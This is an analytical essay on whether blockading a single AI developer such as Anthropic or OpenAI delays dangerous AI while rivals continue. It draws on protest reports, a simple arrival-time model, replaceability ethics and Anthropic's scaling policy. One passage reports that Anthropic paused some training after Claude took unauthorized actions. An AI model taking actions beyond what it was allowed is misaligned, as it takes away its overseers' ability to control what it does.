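# Does Obstructing One AI Company Reduce Risk If Its Competitors Carry On?

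## Blockades of single AI companies and the objection they face

Since October 2024, activists in the United States have repeatedly blocked the entrances of companies that build advanced AI, because they fear the technology could escape human control and threaten human survival. One blockade took place in San Francisco on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, held its initial public offering (IPO) and its shares began trading publicly. Around noon, dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway of Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street. Private guards could not persuade them to leave, and the police made arrests at about 2:30 p.m., according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, counted at least four protesters in handcuffs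 for blocking the lobby doors. Pho reported that, according to a police lieutenant, the four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free.

The people in the doorway were part of a rally of over 100, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, attended, as did David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal. Some of the crowd worried about a financial bubble, but the main demand was a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, one of those blocking the door, told Focal News that she had come to Anthropic because it was the company closest to achieving this. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety research nonprofit Palisade Research, wanted governments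 to forbid the work.

Obstruction is non-violent action meant to hinder a company's work, such as blocking an entrance. Marches and hunger strikes outside a company's building are not obstruction, since staff can still walk in as usual. They can slow a company only by persuading somebody, whereas a blockade might in principle slow it without persuading anyone. The direct effect has been tiny so far. The November blockade lasted about two and a half hours, and blocking a doorway does not affect the data centres where companies train AI models.

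### Blockades, marches and hunger strikes since 2024

PauseAI and Stop AI have both shaped this kind of protest. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, campaigns lawfully for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner had both taken part in it, but they wanted civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI's separate American organisation, said she had "kicked them out" over this (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which, like PauseAI, rejects violence. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed both founders the year before. Reichstadter was nevertheless one of the four people police arrested at Anthropic in November, while Stop AI's demonstrators held signs around the building.

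Stop AI's first announced target was OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser announced a sit-in at the company's office gate at noon on 21 October 2024. The same few people planned to block the gate, accept arrest, and return after each release until a court kept them in custody. The organiser hoped both to hamper OpenAI and to draw public attention. In an invitation to one of its protests, Stop AI described OpenAI as "the company leading the race" to AI smarter than any human expert. Thomas Sorgen gave much the same reason for choosing Anthropic in 2026. Protesters tend to target whichever company they believe is in front, which matters a good deal when considering what its competitors will do.

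The best documented early blockade took place on 22 February 2025, when members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, which also records the 2026 conviction of one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn. Police arrested three people for trespassing. The group wanted OpenAI shut down and a permanent government ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outdoes people at most things, according to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* points out that it was a Saturday and OpenAI's offices were closed.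 The blockade can therefore hardly have delayed any research. In December 2025 Reichstadter was jailed again, this time for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from the premises.

By then Reichstadter had also tried a hunger strike. In September 2025 he stopped eating outside Anthropic's offices, after delivering a letter that asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) described three men on hunger strike in the two cities, including Reichstadter. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, fasted outside the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he demanded that the laboratory's head publicly promise to halt if all the other major companies agreed to do so. The London fast ended first. Reichstadter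 ended his after 30 days, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026).

Trazzi later helped organise Stop the AI Race, a campaign that relies on marches and rallies. Futurism reported that nearly 200 people rallied with it outside Anthropic in March 2026 and asked Amodei to commit publicly to a pause. On 11 July, hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind a banner that read "Stop the AI race". Hunter (2026) documented the day in *Photos*. Visiting three companies answers the complaint that protesters single out one firm, but the marchers were not trying to blockade any of them.

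Another hunger strike is under way at Anthropic in December 2026. Elliot Callender, 22, began it on 23 November and was still there on 2 December, his tenth day (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). He has named eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. Anthropic could meet one of them alone and fairly cheaply by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, and Callender says he would then take the same demand to OpenAI. It could also meet another by halting all its AI development and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet others by ratifying a treaty against further AI development, or by issuing an executive order in California or Washington that stops domestic recursive self-improvement. The full list, in TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026),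 also includes the failure of his health and a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours.

Some recent obstruction has had other purposes. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office, and police arrested 13 of them after two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT organised the protest over jobs, water and the industry's money in elections. About ten days before Anthropic's listing, a dozen members of three New York groups entered the company's New York lobby to protest against the share sale and "AI billionaires" (Pak, 2026, *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*). On the morning of the listing, police arrested at least four people who had rushed to block the door of the Nasdaq exchange in Times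 Square. Those protesters objected to the exposure of workers' pensions to an AI bubble and to military uses of Claude (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*).

The objection that competitors will carry on is mainly a problem for people who blockade a company to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who fears human extinction gains nothing from a halt at OpenAI if another company builds the same system in the same month. But if the protest is about what OpenAI spends on elections, getting it to spend less achieves something even if Google spends as before.

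### The developers and the race between them

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. At the end of 2026, the leading three are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and several Chinese companies compete with them, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The field is small because the work needs scarce experts and hardware. According to *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), only a few thousand experts know how to pursue AI far beyond human ability, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of extremely complex hardware to do it.

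Protesters say that these companies are in a race, and the developers' own statements partly support this. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to hurry or cut precautions because others may get there first. Suppose that two developers would each like six more months to test a new model for safety. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one does, its model comes out half a year after the other's, and customers, investors and staff may have moved by then. A developer that cannot tell whether its rival will wait therefore has a reason to skip the testing, even though both would prefer that both test. The prospect of recursive self-improvement adds to this pressure, because if every improved model is also better at making the next one, a company that starts the process a few months early might never be caught.

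Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this pattern, although it also fits a less flattering one. In June the company published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years, and it called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause for a time. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidential papers a few days earlier for a share sale at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. After incidents in which Claude had taken unauthorised actions, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way of pacing the whole industry (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In November it disclosed in its papers for the share sale that its technology had passed a threshold that called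 for precautions against recursive self-improvement. Davis reported that critics, including prominent advocates of faster AI development, then accused it of being disingenuous about safety. They may be right, but a developer that sincerely wanted everybody to slow down, and was afraid to do so alone, would have made much the same statements.

### The test of a reasonable chance of success

A blockade burdens people who never agreed to it: employees who cannot reach their desks, anyone else who uses the building, and the police and courts. People who write about the ethics of protest usually hold that such disruption should have a serious cause and a reasonable chance of doing enough good to justify the burden, and that milder methods should have failed or look hopeless. Campaigners often accept that last condition in practice. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes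 sit-ins and blockades as the next step when demonstrations gain too little traction. The necessity defence, which Stop AI's organisers planned to plead in court, rests on a related idea, since it can excuse a crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm.

How likely a blockade must be to succeed depends on the stakes, and here the protesters have a serious point. Kaufmyn told KQED that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what others would do if they believed the same. If, purely for illustration, a blockade had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing eight billion deaths, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which is a lot to weigh against a blocked entrance and a few court appearances.

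The same calculation can also count against a blockade. If the blockade also had two chances in a million of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the expected result would be a net loss of 8,000 lives. High stakes magnify an action's expected harm as well as its expected benefit. So the protester needs some reason to think that a blockade is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, and sincere concern about the danger is not such a reason.

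People who share the protesters' fears disagree about whether the protesters have such a reason. The 2025 fast at Anthropic started an argument on an online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can. One commenter, replying to *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, thought the fast would mostly reach people who already agreed with it. The commenter argued that, with so little to gain, the harms should decide the matter, including encouraging others to starve themselves. Another was undecided about hunger strikes but thought people in the movement were far too quick to call them useless. Neither had much evidence. A blockade presumably has to meet a stricter standard than a fast, because it burdens others by design, while a fast mainly burdens the person fasting.

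The answer also depends on what counts as doing good. A blockade could make one company lose a working day without delaying the arrival of dangerous AI. It could also help to bring about a law even if the company lost less than an hour of work.

Critics of the blockades make three objections based on what other developers would do. The first is that competitors would do the same work at nearly the same time, so stopping one company would hardly delay the danger. The second is that obstruction may hold back a relatively careful company and let a less careful one move ahead. The third is that a slowdown in the United States would help developers abroad, above all in China, whom neither the protesters nor American lawmakers can stop. Many protesters reply that they want to change the rules and norms for the whole industry, and that the company they blockade is only the place where they make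 that demand.

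## The objection that competitors will do the work instead

Many people who make this objection share the protesters' fear of very powerful AI. What they doubt is that stopping one company would help. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Several developers are working towards the same dangerous capability, and they are not far apart.
2. If one of them stops or slows down, the others will carry on.
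3. The danger begins once anybody has the capability, whoever that is.
4. So stopping one developer postpones the danger by little or nothing.

Critics often add that the company's customers, staff and money would go to its competitors and speed them up.

Anthropic made much the same argument when it called for a slowdown on 4 June 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a pause by one developer alone would accomplish much less than a joint pause. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but "it would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation they wanted. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They did not expect goodwill to be enough, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos,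 and whoever kept going could inherit the lead.

Anthropic added that it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is close to a conditional pause, in which a developer promises to halt on the same condition, but an expectation is weaker than a promise. By November the company's chief executive sounded less open to stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, though he did want the industry to slow down.

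Anthropic has an obvious interest in concluding that it should not stop alone. That doesn't make the conclusion false, but it is a reason to check the argument. "Much less" is also a weaker claim than "nothing".

The evidence that rivals would carry on is suggestive at best. Fudan University pointed out that Google released a new model, Gemma 4 12B, the day before Anthropic's statement, that Meta launched an AI agent for businesses the same week, and that Anthropic released two advanced models on 9 June. Clearly nobody stopped because Anthropic had raised the subject. But Anthropic hadn't stopped either, so we can infer little from this about what its rivals would do if it did.

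### The idea of replaceability

Replaceability is the degree to which others would do the work if one actor did not. The idea is familiar from the ethics of career choice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2014) imagined a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in a poor country. Many people want such jobs, so if Sophie turned this one down, the charity would hire somebody else, who might save nine. By taking the job, she would save one extra life a week. MacAskill thought she would usually do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of her salary, because whoever held that job in her place would probably donate little.

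He applied the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can donate more. If she had refused, another engineer would have taken the job, and the company would have emitted at least as much carbon dioxide. So her decision makes nobody worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. The objection to the blockades is similar, with an AI company in place of the engineer. If the company were gone, the world would get nearly the same AI from somebody else.

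People who had helped to develop this argument also saw its limits. MacAskill noted that replacement could be much more complex than in his example. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argued that one has to follow a chain of replacements, since the person who takes Sophie's place leaves another position, which somebody else then fills. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that the two men founded, later admitted in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that it had overemphasised the idea. It advised readers who heard that a job would have little impact, because someone else would do it, to ask for the details. Being confident of such a claim would require a much more detailed analysis, like the one the organisation had done for doctors.

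A rival AI company also differs from the charity's second-choice applicant, who does nothing for the charity unless Sophie declines. Google is already building its own models and will continue whether or not Anthropic stops. This makes replacement easier, since nobody has to hire or train a substitute. But if the substitute is behind, the work gets finished later, and how much later matters a lot to a protester who wants more time.

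### A simple model of arrival times

Suppose that the leading developer would reach some dangerous capability in month T1, and the runner-up in month T2. The gap between them is the leader's lead. Obstruction delays the leader by *d* months. The runner-up meanwhile gains *a* months, because some of the leader's customers, chips or staff move to it. The capability first appears on whichever date is earlier:

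First arrival = min(T1 + d, T2 − a)

The net delay is how much later the capability first appears anywhere, after competitors have responded. In this model it equals *d* or the lead minus *a*, whichever is smaller.

Let T1 be 12, T2 be 14 and *d* be 3. The leader then arrives in month 15, and the result depends on how much the runner-up gains:

| Months the runner-up gains (a) | Runner-up arrives | First arrival | Net delay |
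|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 14 | Month 14 | 2 months |
| 1 | Month 13 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| 2 | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| 3 | Month 11 | Month 11 | −1 month (the capability arrives earlier) |

If nothing moves to the runner-up, obstructing the front-runner for three months delays the danger by two months, even though the runner-up takes the lead, as Anthropic warned. A change of front-runner therefore doesn't show that a pause has achieved nothing.

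Now suppose that the obstruction delays the leader by only one month. The leader arrives in month 13, still ahead of the runner-up, so the danger is postponed by the full month. When nothing moves to rivals, they offset none of a delay shorter than the lead, but most of a much longer one. Even if protesters closed the leading company for good, the runner-up would arrive in month 14, so they would gain only two months. Stop AI wanted OpenAI shut down. In this model, that alone could postpone the danger by at most OpenAI's lead. To gain more time, the group would have to stop the next company too, and then the one after that.

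The choice of company therefore matters. If protesters delay the runner-up by three months instead, it reaches the capability in month 17, but the leader still reaches it in month 12, so the capability arrives no later. If some of the runner-up's staff or customers move to the leader, it arrives a little sooner. Outsiders may not know who is ahead, because developers do not always release their best models. Suppose a protester thinks a company is equally likely to be two months ahead of its only rival or two months behind, and that a blockade would delay it by three months. If the rival gains nothing, the blockade delays the capability by two months if the company is ahead and not at all if it is behind, for an expected delay of one month. But if the rival gains a month, blockading the leader delays the capability by one month and blockading the runner-up brings it forward by one month, so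 the expected delay is zero.

Obstruction brings the capability forward only if the runner-up gains more time than the leader's lead. A gain of three weeks would be enough if the lead were two weeks, but not if it were two months. A narrow lead therefore limits the possible benefit of obstruction and makes harm easier to cause. The total number of competitors matters less than people tend to assume, because a tenth developer that is two years behind does not affect when the capability arrives unless it overtakes everyone in front of it.

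AI can improve noticeably in two months. Anthropic reported that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete had been doubling roughly every four months. On that trend, after two months they could complete tasks about 1.4 times as long. Whether the extra time would be useful depends on whether anybody used it to make AI safer, which the model does not cover.

The blockades so far have probably done little to delay even the targeted company, which is a bigger problem for them than competitors. Net delay cannot be larger than *d* in this model, and *d* was probably zero when Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors shut on a Saturday. Even losing a working day would not necessarily delay a new model by a day, because staff can work from home or catch up later. Blocking the doors also doesn't stop AI from writing code. Anthropic said that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the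 code that the company added to its codebase, and that AI agents could work for hours on their own.

### How quickly rivals could benefit

If protesters delayed a leading developer by several months, its rivals would probably gain customers first. A business that pays for one AI model can often switch to another quickly, especially if it already uses both. But the rival needs chips to serve its new customers, and it can't use those same chips to train its next model. Until it can buy more, the new customers may increase its revenue more than they speed up its research.

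Competitors need time to turn money into computing power. According to Fudan University, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in 2026. If investors had given some of that to a competitor, it would still have had to wait for chips and electricity. Anthropic listed chip manufacturing and power grid expansion among the things that might hold back progress. If they do, a competitor with more money may just pay more for much the same equipment. A blockaded company that loses a few weeks also keeps the chips it already has.

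The effect of staff leaving is harder to predict. Experts are so scarce that a rival might benefit a great deal from hiring a few of the leader's best researchers. But by Todd's chain of replacements, a rival that would otherwise have hired other good people gains only the difference between them and the leader's researchers. Some who leave may not want to do the work anywhere. Jacob Coxon, for example, attended the November rally.

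All of this suggests that rivals would gain little from a short interruption. They would gain more from a long one, as customers sign new contracts, investors lose patience and researchers get bored. Suppose that the runner-up gains half a month for every month the leader loses, and that the lead is again two months. Delaying the leader by one and a third months then postpones the capability the most, by the full length of the delay. A three-month delay postpones it by only half a month, a four-month delay doesn't postpone it at all, and anything longer brings it forward. The figure of a half is invented, but whenever rivals gain steadily from the leader's delays, more obstruction beyond some point makes the capability arrive sooner than less obstruction would.

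### Followers who copy the leader

So far this section has assumed that the runner-up's progress depends on the leader's only through the resources that move between them. But developers also learn a lot from each other. When one company shows that a method works, others can skip the experiments that would have failed. A strong new model also gives competitors a reason to hurry and helps them persuade investors to fund the next one. If the leader slows down, its followers lose some of this help.

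Amodei hopes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because good researchers and customers prefer careful companies. He thought this worked best when Anthropic was in the lead, but he admitted in November 2026 that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He called this a real tension, and said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He didn't say how much faster the field moves because of Anthropic, and I doubt anyone knows.

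We can add copying to the model. Let *c* be the number of months the runner-up loses because it has less to learn from the leader. Then:

First arrival = min(T1 + d, T2 − a + c)

In the worst case from the table, the runner-up gained three months and the capability arrived a month early. If the runner-up also loses two months because the leader's results come late, it reaches the capability in month 13, and the obstruction delays it by a month. If the runner-up gains one month and loses two, it gets there in month 15, at the same time as the delayed leader, and the delay is the full three months. With this loss included, obstruction brings the capability forward only if the runner-up's net gain, *a* minus *c*, is larger than the lead.

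Protesters' best answer to the claim that competitors will simply take over is probably that competitors copy the leader, so slowing the leader slows them too. But how much they can copy depends on how much the leader reveals. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations, according to Fudan University. Competitors could still learn from the announcement that such a model was possible, and Google was among the organisations with access, but most developers could not study the model closely. If the leading companies keep more of their work secret, slowing one of them will do less to slow the others.

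The copying effect also applies mainly to the leading company. If protesters delay a company that mostly follows others, its competitors lose very little.

### A comparison with oil

Environmental campaigners met the same objection when they tried to stop the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried oil from Canada's oil sands to the United States. Supporters of the pipeline replied that somebody would produce and burn the oil anyway. Resilience's *Keystone XL’s Climate Impact Could Be Four Times Greater* quotes Ken Salazar, a former US Secretary of the Interior: "At the end of the day, we are going to be consuming that oil."

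Economists can estimate how much of one producer's lost output its competitors would replace. Lazarus and Erickson (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, used a simple model of supply and demand. If the pipeline led to more oil production, the world price would fall slightly, so people would use more oil and some other producers would cut back. They estimated that each extra barrel from the oil sands would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. By the same estimate, keeping a barrel in the ground would lead other producers to supply about 0.4 barrels in its place, and world consumption would fall by about 0.6 barrels.

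The estimate depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. In the main version of the model, a 1% price rise leads other producers to supply 0.13% more and consumers to use 0.2% less. So if campaigners withhold 0.33% of world supply, other producers replace 0.13 percentage points of it and consumption falls by the remaining 0.2, about 60% of the amount withheld.

This result came from a model whose assumptions other people disputed. Lazarus and Erickson estimated that the pipeline could add from almost nothing to 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The State Department had estimated 1 to 27 million tonnes, without counting the effect on world oil markets. After criticism from the energy analyst Michael Levi, Lazarus and Erickson showed in *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either* (2014) that their upper figure would fall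 to 54 million tonnes if other producers responded much more strongly to prices. Another commentator, Andrew Leach, assumed that trains could carry all of the oil instead, in which case the pipeline would make almost no difference.

Leach's point applies rather well to blockades. The same producer could still sell the same oil by sending it on trains, just as the staff of a blockaded company can still do the same work on laptops at home. This problem is separate from competition, since protesters could face it even if the company had no competitors.

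The comparison shows that others doing some of the work is very different from others doing all of it, but we can't use it to estimate the share in AI. With the invented numbers in the table, competitors offset a third of the three-month delay if they gain nothing, and two thirds if they gain a month. The value of what remains also differs, because every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air makes climate change a little less bad, but if the first sufficiently powerful AI system would cause a catastrophe, the remaining delay only postpones that catastrophe unless people use the time to prevent it.

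### Whether the company has an excuse

If the critics are right that competitors would replace any developer that stopped, does that excuse a company for going ahead? The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, later published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job if he didn't. Glover noted that the same argument could defend almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do it. Yet he thought it was very hard to refute if one judges actions by their consequences.

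Glover had a good reply to this objection for harms that come in small amounts. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers are just as hungry as the week before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm. If every frontier developer speeds up the whole field a little, we can similarly hold each one responsible for a fraction of any resulting harm.

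The first dangerous system is a harder case, because there may be nothing to divide. If another company would have built it in the same month, this company's work did not change the date. For cases like this, Glover looked at side effects. A scientist who refuses to develop weapons can do something more useful instead. His refusal may make the work less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Glover admitted that this might not be enough to condemn an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of a job, but a refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. A leading AI company is much more like Russell, because governments, investors and competitors would all notice if it stopped.

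Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of Glover's paper for students, mentions a further worry that if people came to believe harmful acts are fine whenever they make no difference, they would use this to rationalise terrible behaviour on very weak evidence. That could happen in a race, where each company has a strong incentive to believe that the others would never stop.

Derek Parfit objected to the excuse on other grounds. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described two people, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither made things worse for him, given the other. If we consider each act separately, it seems that neither person did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act itself harms nobody. By the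 same reasoning, if two companies each build a system that would cause a catastrophe, neither is excused because the other would have caused one anyway.

Parfit later gave up this solution. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft (Parfit 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He argued that what a person ought to do depends on the likely results of their own act, given what they have reason to believe about everyone else. Suppose holding back can't make things worse, and would make them better if enough others did the same. Then people who care about consequences should hold back if there is even the slightest chance that enough others will. When holding back alone would do harm, it can be right to go ahead if the others will.

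This weakens the case of a company whose only excuse is that others would do the work. If its competitors would merely replace it, a halt would do the world no harm, and it might do a great deal of good if they halted too. The company would lose money, and Parfit accepted that a pointless cost counts against holding back. But even a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe would outweigh that cost. So to justify carrying on, a company has to argue that stopping alone would make things worse. Anthropic suggests this when it warns that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

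The best defence of such a company comes from MacAskill's work. He discussed Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. On this view, taking part in something harmful can be admirable if one does less harm than one's replacement would. Amodei makes a similar case for Anthropic, saying its founders hoped to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world where the company did not exist. But Schindler slowed the work down, and if Anthropic speeds up the whole field by being ahead, the benefit of its extra care has to outweigh the harm of losing that time.

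The company's motives may matter too. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's idea that an act can be wrong because of what a group does, and suggests that in such cases whether people act wrongly depends on their intentions. On that view, if two developers join the race and have the same effect on the arrival date, the one that joins to make money could be acting wrongly while the one that joins to make AI safer is not.

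A protester can accept all of these criticisms and still have no answer to the objection. Suppose a bystander could knock the gun out of X's hand but could not reach Y. X has no excuse for shooting, but stopping only X would not save the victim. Parfit held that the act that benefits people most is the one that leaves them best off overall, regardless of how much of the benefit we would normally credit to the person who acts. If the bystander could have used the same few seconds to save someone else, he should have done that. Similarly, a company can be wrong to build a dangerous system even if blockading its offices protects nobody.

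The protesters might reply that their blockade is one of a set of acts that together would help. Parfit's example of such a set is a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only an extra drop or so, but together the pints relieve a lot of suffering. However, Parfit said in the book that people ought to contribute when they believe that enough others will. Blockades so far have usually targeted one company at a time, so protesters who obstruct Anthropic have little reason to believe that others will obstruct Google, OpenAI and every other serious competitor long enough to make a difference.

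If competitors copy the leading company and move quickly partly because it does, that weakens both the company's excuse that its own work changes nothing and the critics' objection that slowing it would change nothing. If competitors would go just as fast without it, the protester may still be right to condemn the company. But it would be hard to justify blocking its doors as a way of delaying the danger, so the protester would need to show that the blockade does some other good.

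## The objection that less cautious companies gain

If competitors do a blockaded company's work in its place, the protesters have wasted their own time and other people's. A more serious objection is that they may have made a catastrophe more likely. Some developers are more careful than others, so obstruction that slightly delays dangerous AI could still do harm if it lets a less careful company build it first.

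### George and the more zealous chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a famous example of this problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He is in poor health, and his small children are suffering because his wife has to go out to work to support the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George wants to refuse because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that the job will go to someone without scruples who would probably pursue it with more zeal. He wants George to have the job partly because this other candidate alarms him.

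Glover's scientist could say only that his refusal would change nothing, whereas George's would make things worse. So anyone who judges acts purely by their results has to tell George to take the job, and Williams thought such a person would find this obvious. On that view, people are responsible for a bad outcome they knowingly fail to prevent, even if someone else causes it. Williams called this negative responsibility.

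He thought it gave the wrong answer for George. Williams took seriously the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments on which he has built his life. Williams argued that it would be absurd to demand that George set aside such a commitment whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce better results. The demand would attack George's integrity by cutting him off from the convictions behind his actions.

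Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and the captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposed that Jim probably should, though he denied that this was obvious. If a careless company's AI might kill everyone, the stakes look more like Jim's than George's.

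A researcher who wonders whether to join a frontier developer is in roughly George's position, and Williams gives her a reason to stay out even if her replacement would be worse. But a protester isn't being asked to build anything. She is more like someone who stops George from reaching the laboratory while the zealous man waits outside. The zealous man is responsible for what he does next. Williams similarly argued that Jim's refusal would not make the soldiers shoot, and that the captain would be lying if he said Jim had left him no alternative. By the same reasoning, a developer that cuts corners after protesters delay its rival can't blame the protesters. The protesters still have to care whether it cuts corners, because they are obstructing the rival to make a catastrophe less likely and could be doing the opposite.

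### Anthropic's policy on stopping alone

Anthropic makes much the same argument as the older chemist, about itself. Since 2023 it has had voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, called the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 3.0 (2026), it wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the companies with the poorest safeguards would determine how fast everyone moved, and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

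Anthropic had earlier promised more. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the policy researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, it used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause unilaterally, whatever other developers did, if the measures weren't ready in time. However, the policy had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its standards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

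Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, pointed to this history in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, he wrote, but he admitted that it had easily given the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression. They say Anthropic used to start from strict future standards that it could relax if competitors fell short, and now starts from looser ones that it will tighten if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

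An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

1. Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay its work as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
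2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make this argument. Anthropic will then match their precautions or do better, and will delay its work until it can.
3. A competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

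These commitments remain in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December. In the appendix, Anthropic also says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. It added this assurance in April and called the change mostly a clarification. The company is therefore free to stop alone, but its promise to do so applies only when it is well ahead.

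A blockade that shrinks Anthropic's lead could release the company from its promise to use that lead for safety. But the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, and it is difficult to imagine Anthropic having such evidence while OpenAI and Google are competing so hard. Without that evidence, a blockade would not remove much protection.

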